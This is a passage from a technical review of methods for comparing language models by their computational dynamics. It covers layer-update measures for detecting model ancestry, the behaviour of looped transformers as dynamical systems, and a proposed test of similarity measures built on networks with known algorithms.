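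*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses simple measures to detect whether one language model derives from another. For each text and layer, it records the size of the update relative to the state, how this changed from the previous layer, and the distance from the starting vector. These measures are all based on lengths, so they can be compared across models whose units don't correspond. The method subtracts the average over 200 texts and compares layers at the same relative depth.

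In tests on 56 models from seven families, the similarity averaged 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated ones, and a threshold of 0.5 separated them perfectly. Measures based on CKA did much worse. Seven unrelated models had an average CKA of 0.69 even after correction for bias. Without the correction, CKA was 0.976 even between two sets of independent random numbers with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions.

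Tang and colleagues test their method against known answers about the models' ancestry. Two models trained separately might learn the same algorithm, and a measure of shared computation should then rate them as similar, but this test would count that result as an error. The method succeeds partly because it is sensitive to details that separate training runs do not share.

### Looped transformers

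A looped transformer applies one block of layers many times with the same weights:

z(t+1) = F(z(t), e)

Here z holds the vectors of all the tokens, and e is the prompt, which many designs feed in again at every loop. Because the prompt does not change, the system is autonomous, so fixed points, attractors and a single Koopman operator have their usual meaning. Running extra loops gives longer trajectories to analyze. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats reaching a stable fixed point as the completion of the model's reasoning.

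Comparing looped models is still difficult because each prompt defines a different autonomous system, and a longer prompt adds dimensions. As with any input-driven system, two looped models are equivalent only if the same relabelling works for every prompt.

An analyst also has to study the whole update, not just its linear part. *Parcae* (2026) writes the update as

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B e + R(h(t−1), e)

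where R is the nonlinear remainder. In one common design, A is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1. This would normally suggest perfect memory, but R can make the state settle, oscillate or grow.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that many trained looped models settle into a constant cycle through the layers of the block. Other models keep orbiting or drifting. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), it is unclear whether this motion helps the computation or is only a slowly fading remnant after the rest of the state has settled. A dynamical distance would register the motion either way.

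*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Gunn Kim, 2026) shows that networks can perform equally well but have different dynamics. Kim trained 15 small looped networks to decide whether a piece of evidence was positive or negative and to remember the decision after the evidence disappeared. All 15 reached perfect accuracy. Kim then increased the evidence against a stored decision and tracked the fixed point corresponding to that decision.

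In some networks, the fixed point collided with a saddle point and both vanished. In others, it remained but became unstable, and nearby states began to circle it, at about 42 loops per turn in one network. In a third group, it stayed stable throughout. Among ten other networks that differed only in their initial weights, the fixed point collided with a saddle point in five, became unstable with nearby states circling it in one, and stayed stable in one. The remaining three had only one resting state to begin with.

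These networks would be a hard test for DSA. The collision and circling networks had overlapping amounts of rotation in their Jacobians at rest, so recordings near the resting state might not distinguish them. An analyst would need to record each network at several levels of evidence.

### A test with known algorithms

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare two language models by DSA, InputDSA or Koopman spectra and check the result against known algorithms. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues trained transformers as well as recurrent networks, but they compared only the LSTMs by DSA.

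Such a test could start with a task from *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026). The model receives a set of nodes, each with an arrow to another node, and must report where an eight-step walk ends. One algorithm follows one arrow per loop. Another combines the map of arrows with itself in each loop, which gives the destinations after two steps, then four, then eight. Both give the same answer, but the first needs eight loops and the second only three.

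Researchers could build each algorithm into the weights by hand or train networks to produce the right intermediate results. They would then have to confirm that the networks use these results, for example by replacing one and checking that the answer changes as predicted. Training on final answers alone would not be enough, because *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* finds that looped models can reach the same answer in different ways.

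The collection should include several networks per algorithm, with different initial weights and widths, plus copies with their units reordered. All networks should receive the same inputs and have equal accuracy. Networks that finish early should hold their answer so that all recordings have the same length. A useful measure would place networks with the same algorithm closer together than networks with different ones. Its settings should be chosen on a separate set of networks. It should also do better than CKA and the update sizes used by Tang and colleagues.

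The researchers would have to decide in advance how to treat speed. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* includes a model that has only six loops for the eight-step walk and advances at an irregular pace. Under conjugacy it differs from a model that takes one step per loop, but the two might be the same under a looser standard such as orbital equivalence.

A second task could test whether the fitted rates are right. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) studies a model that learns to find a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling the result. If the two largest eigenvalues are 4 and 2, the error in direction roughly halves with each loop after the first few, so the fitted operator should have an eigenvalue near 0.5.

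If a measure passed these tests, researchers could repeat them with ordinary transformers that run the same algorithms with different weights in each layer. A measure that worked only on looped transformers would not be ready for most current language models.
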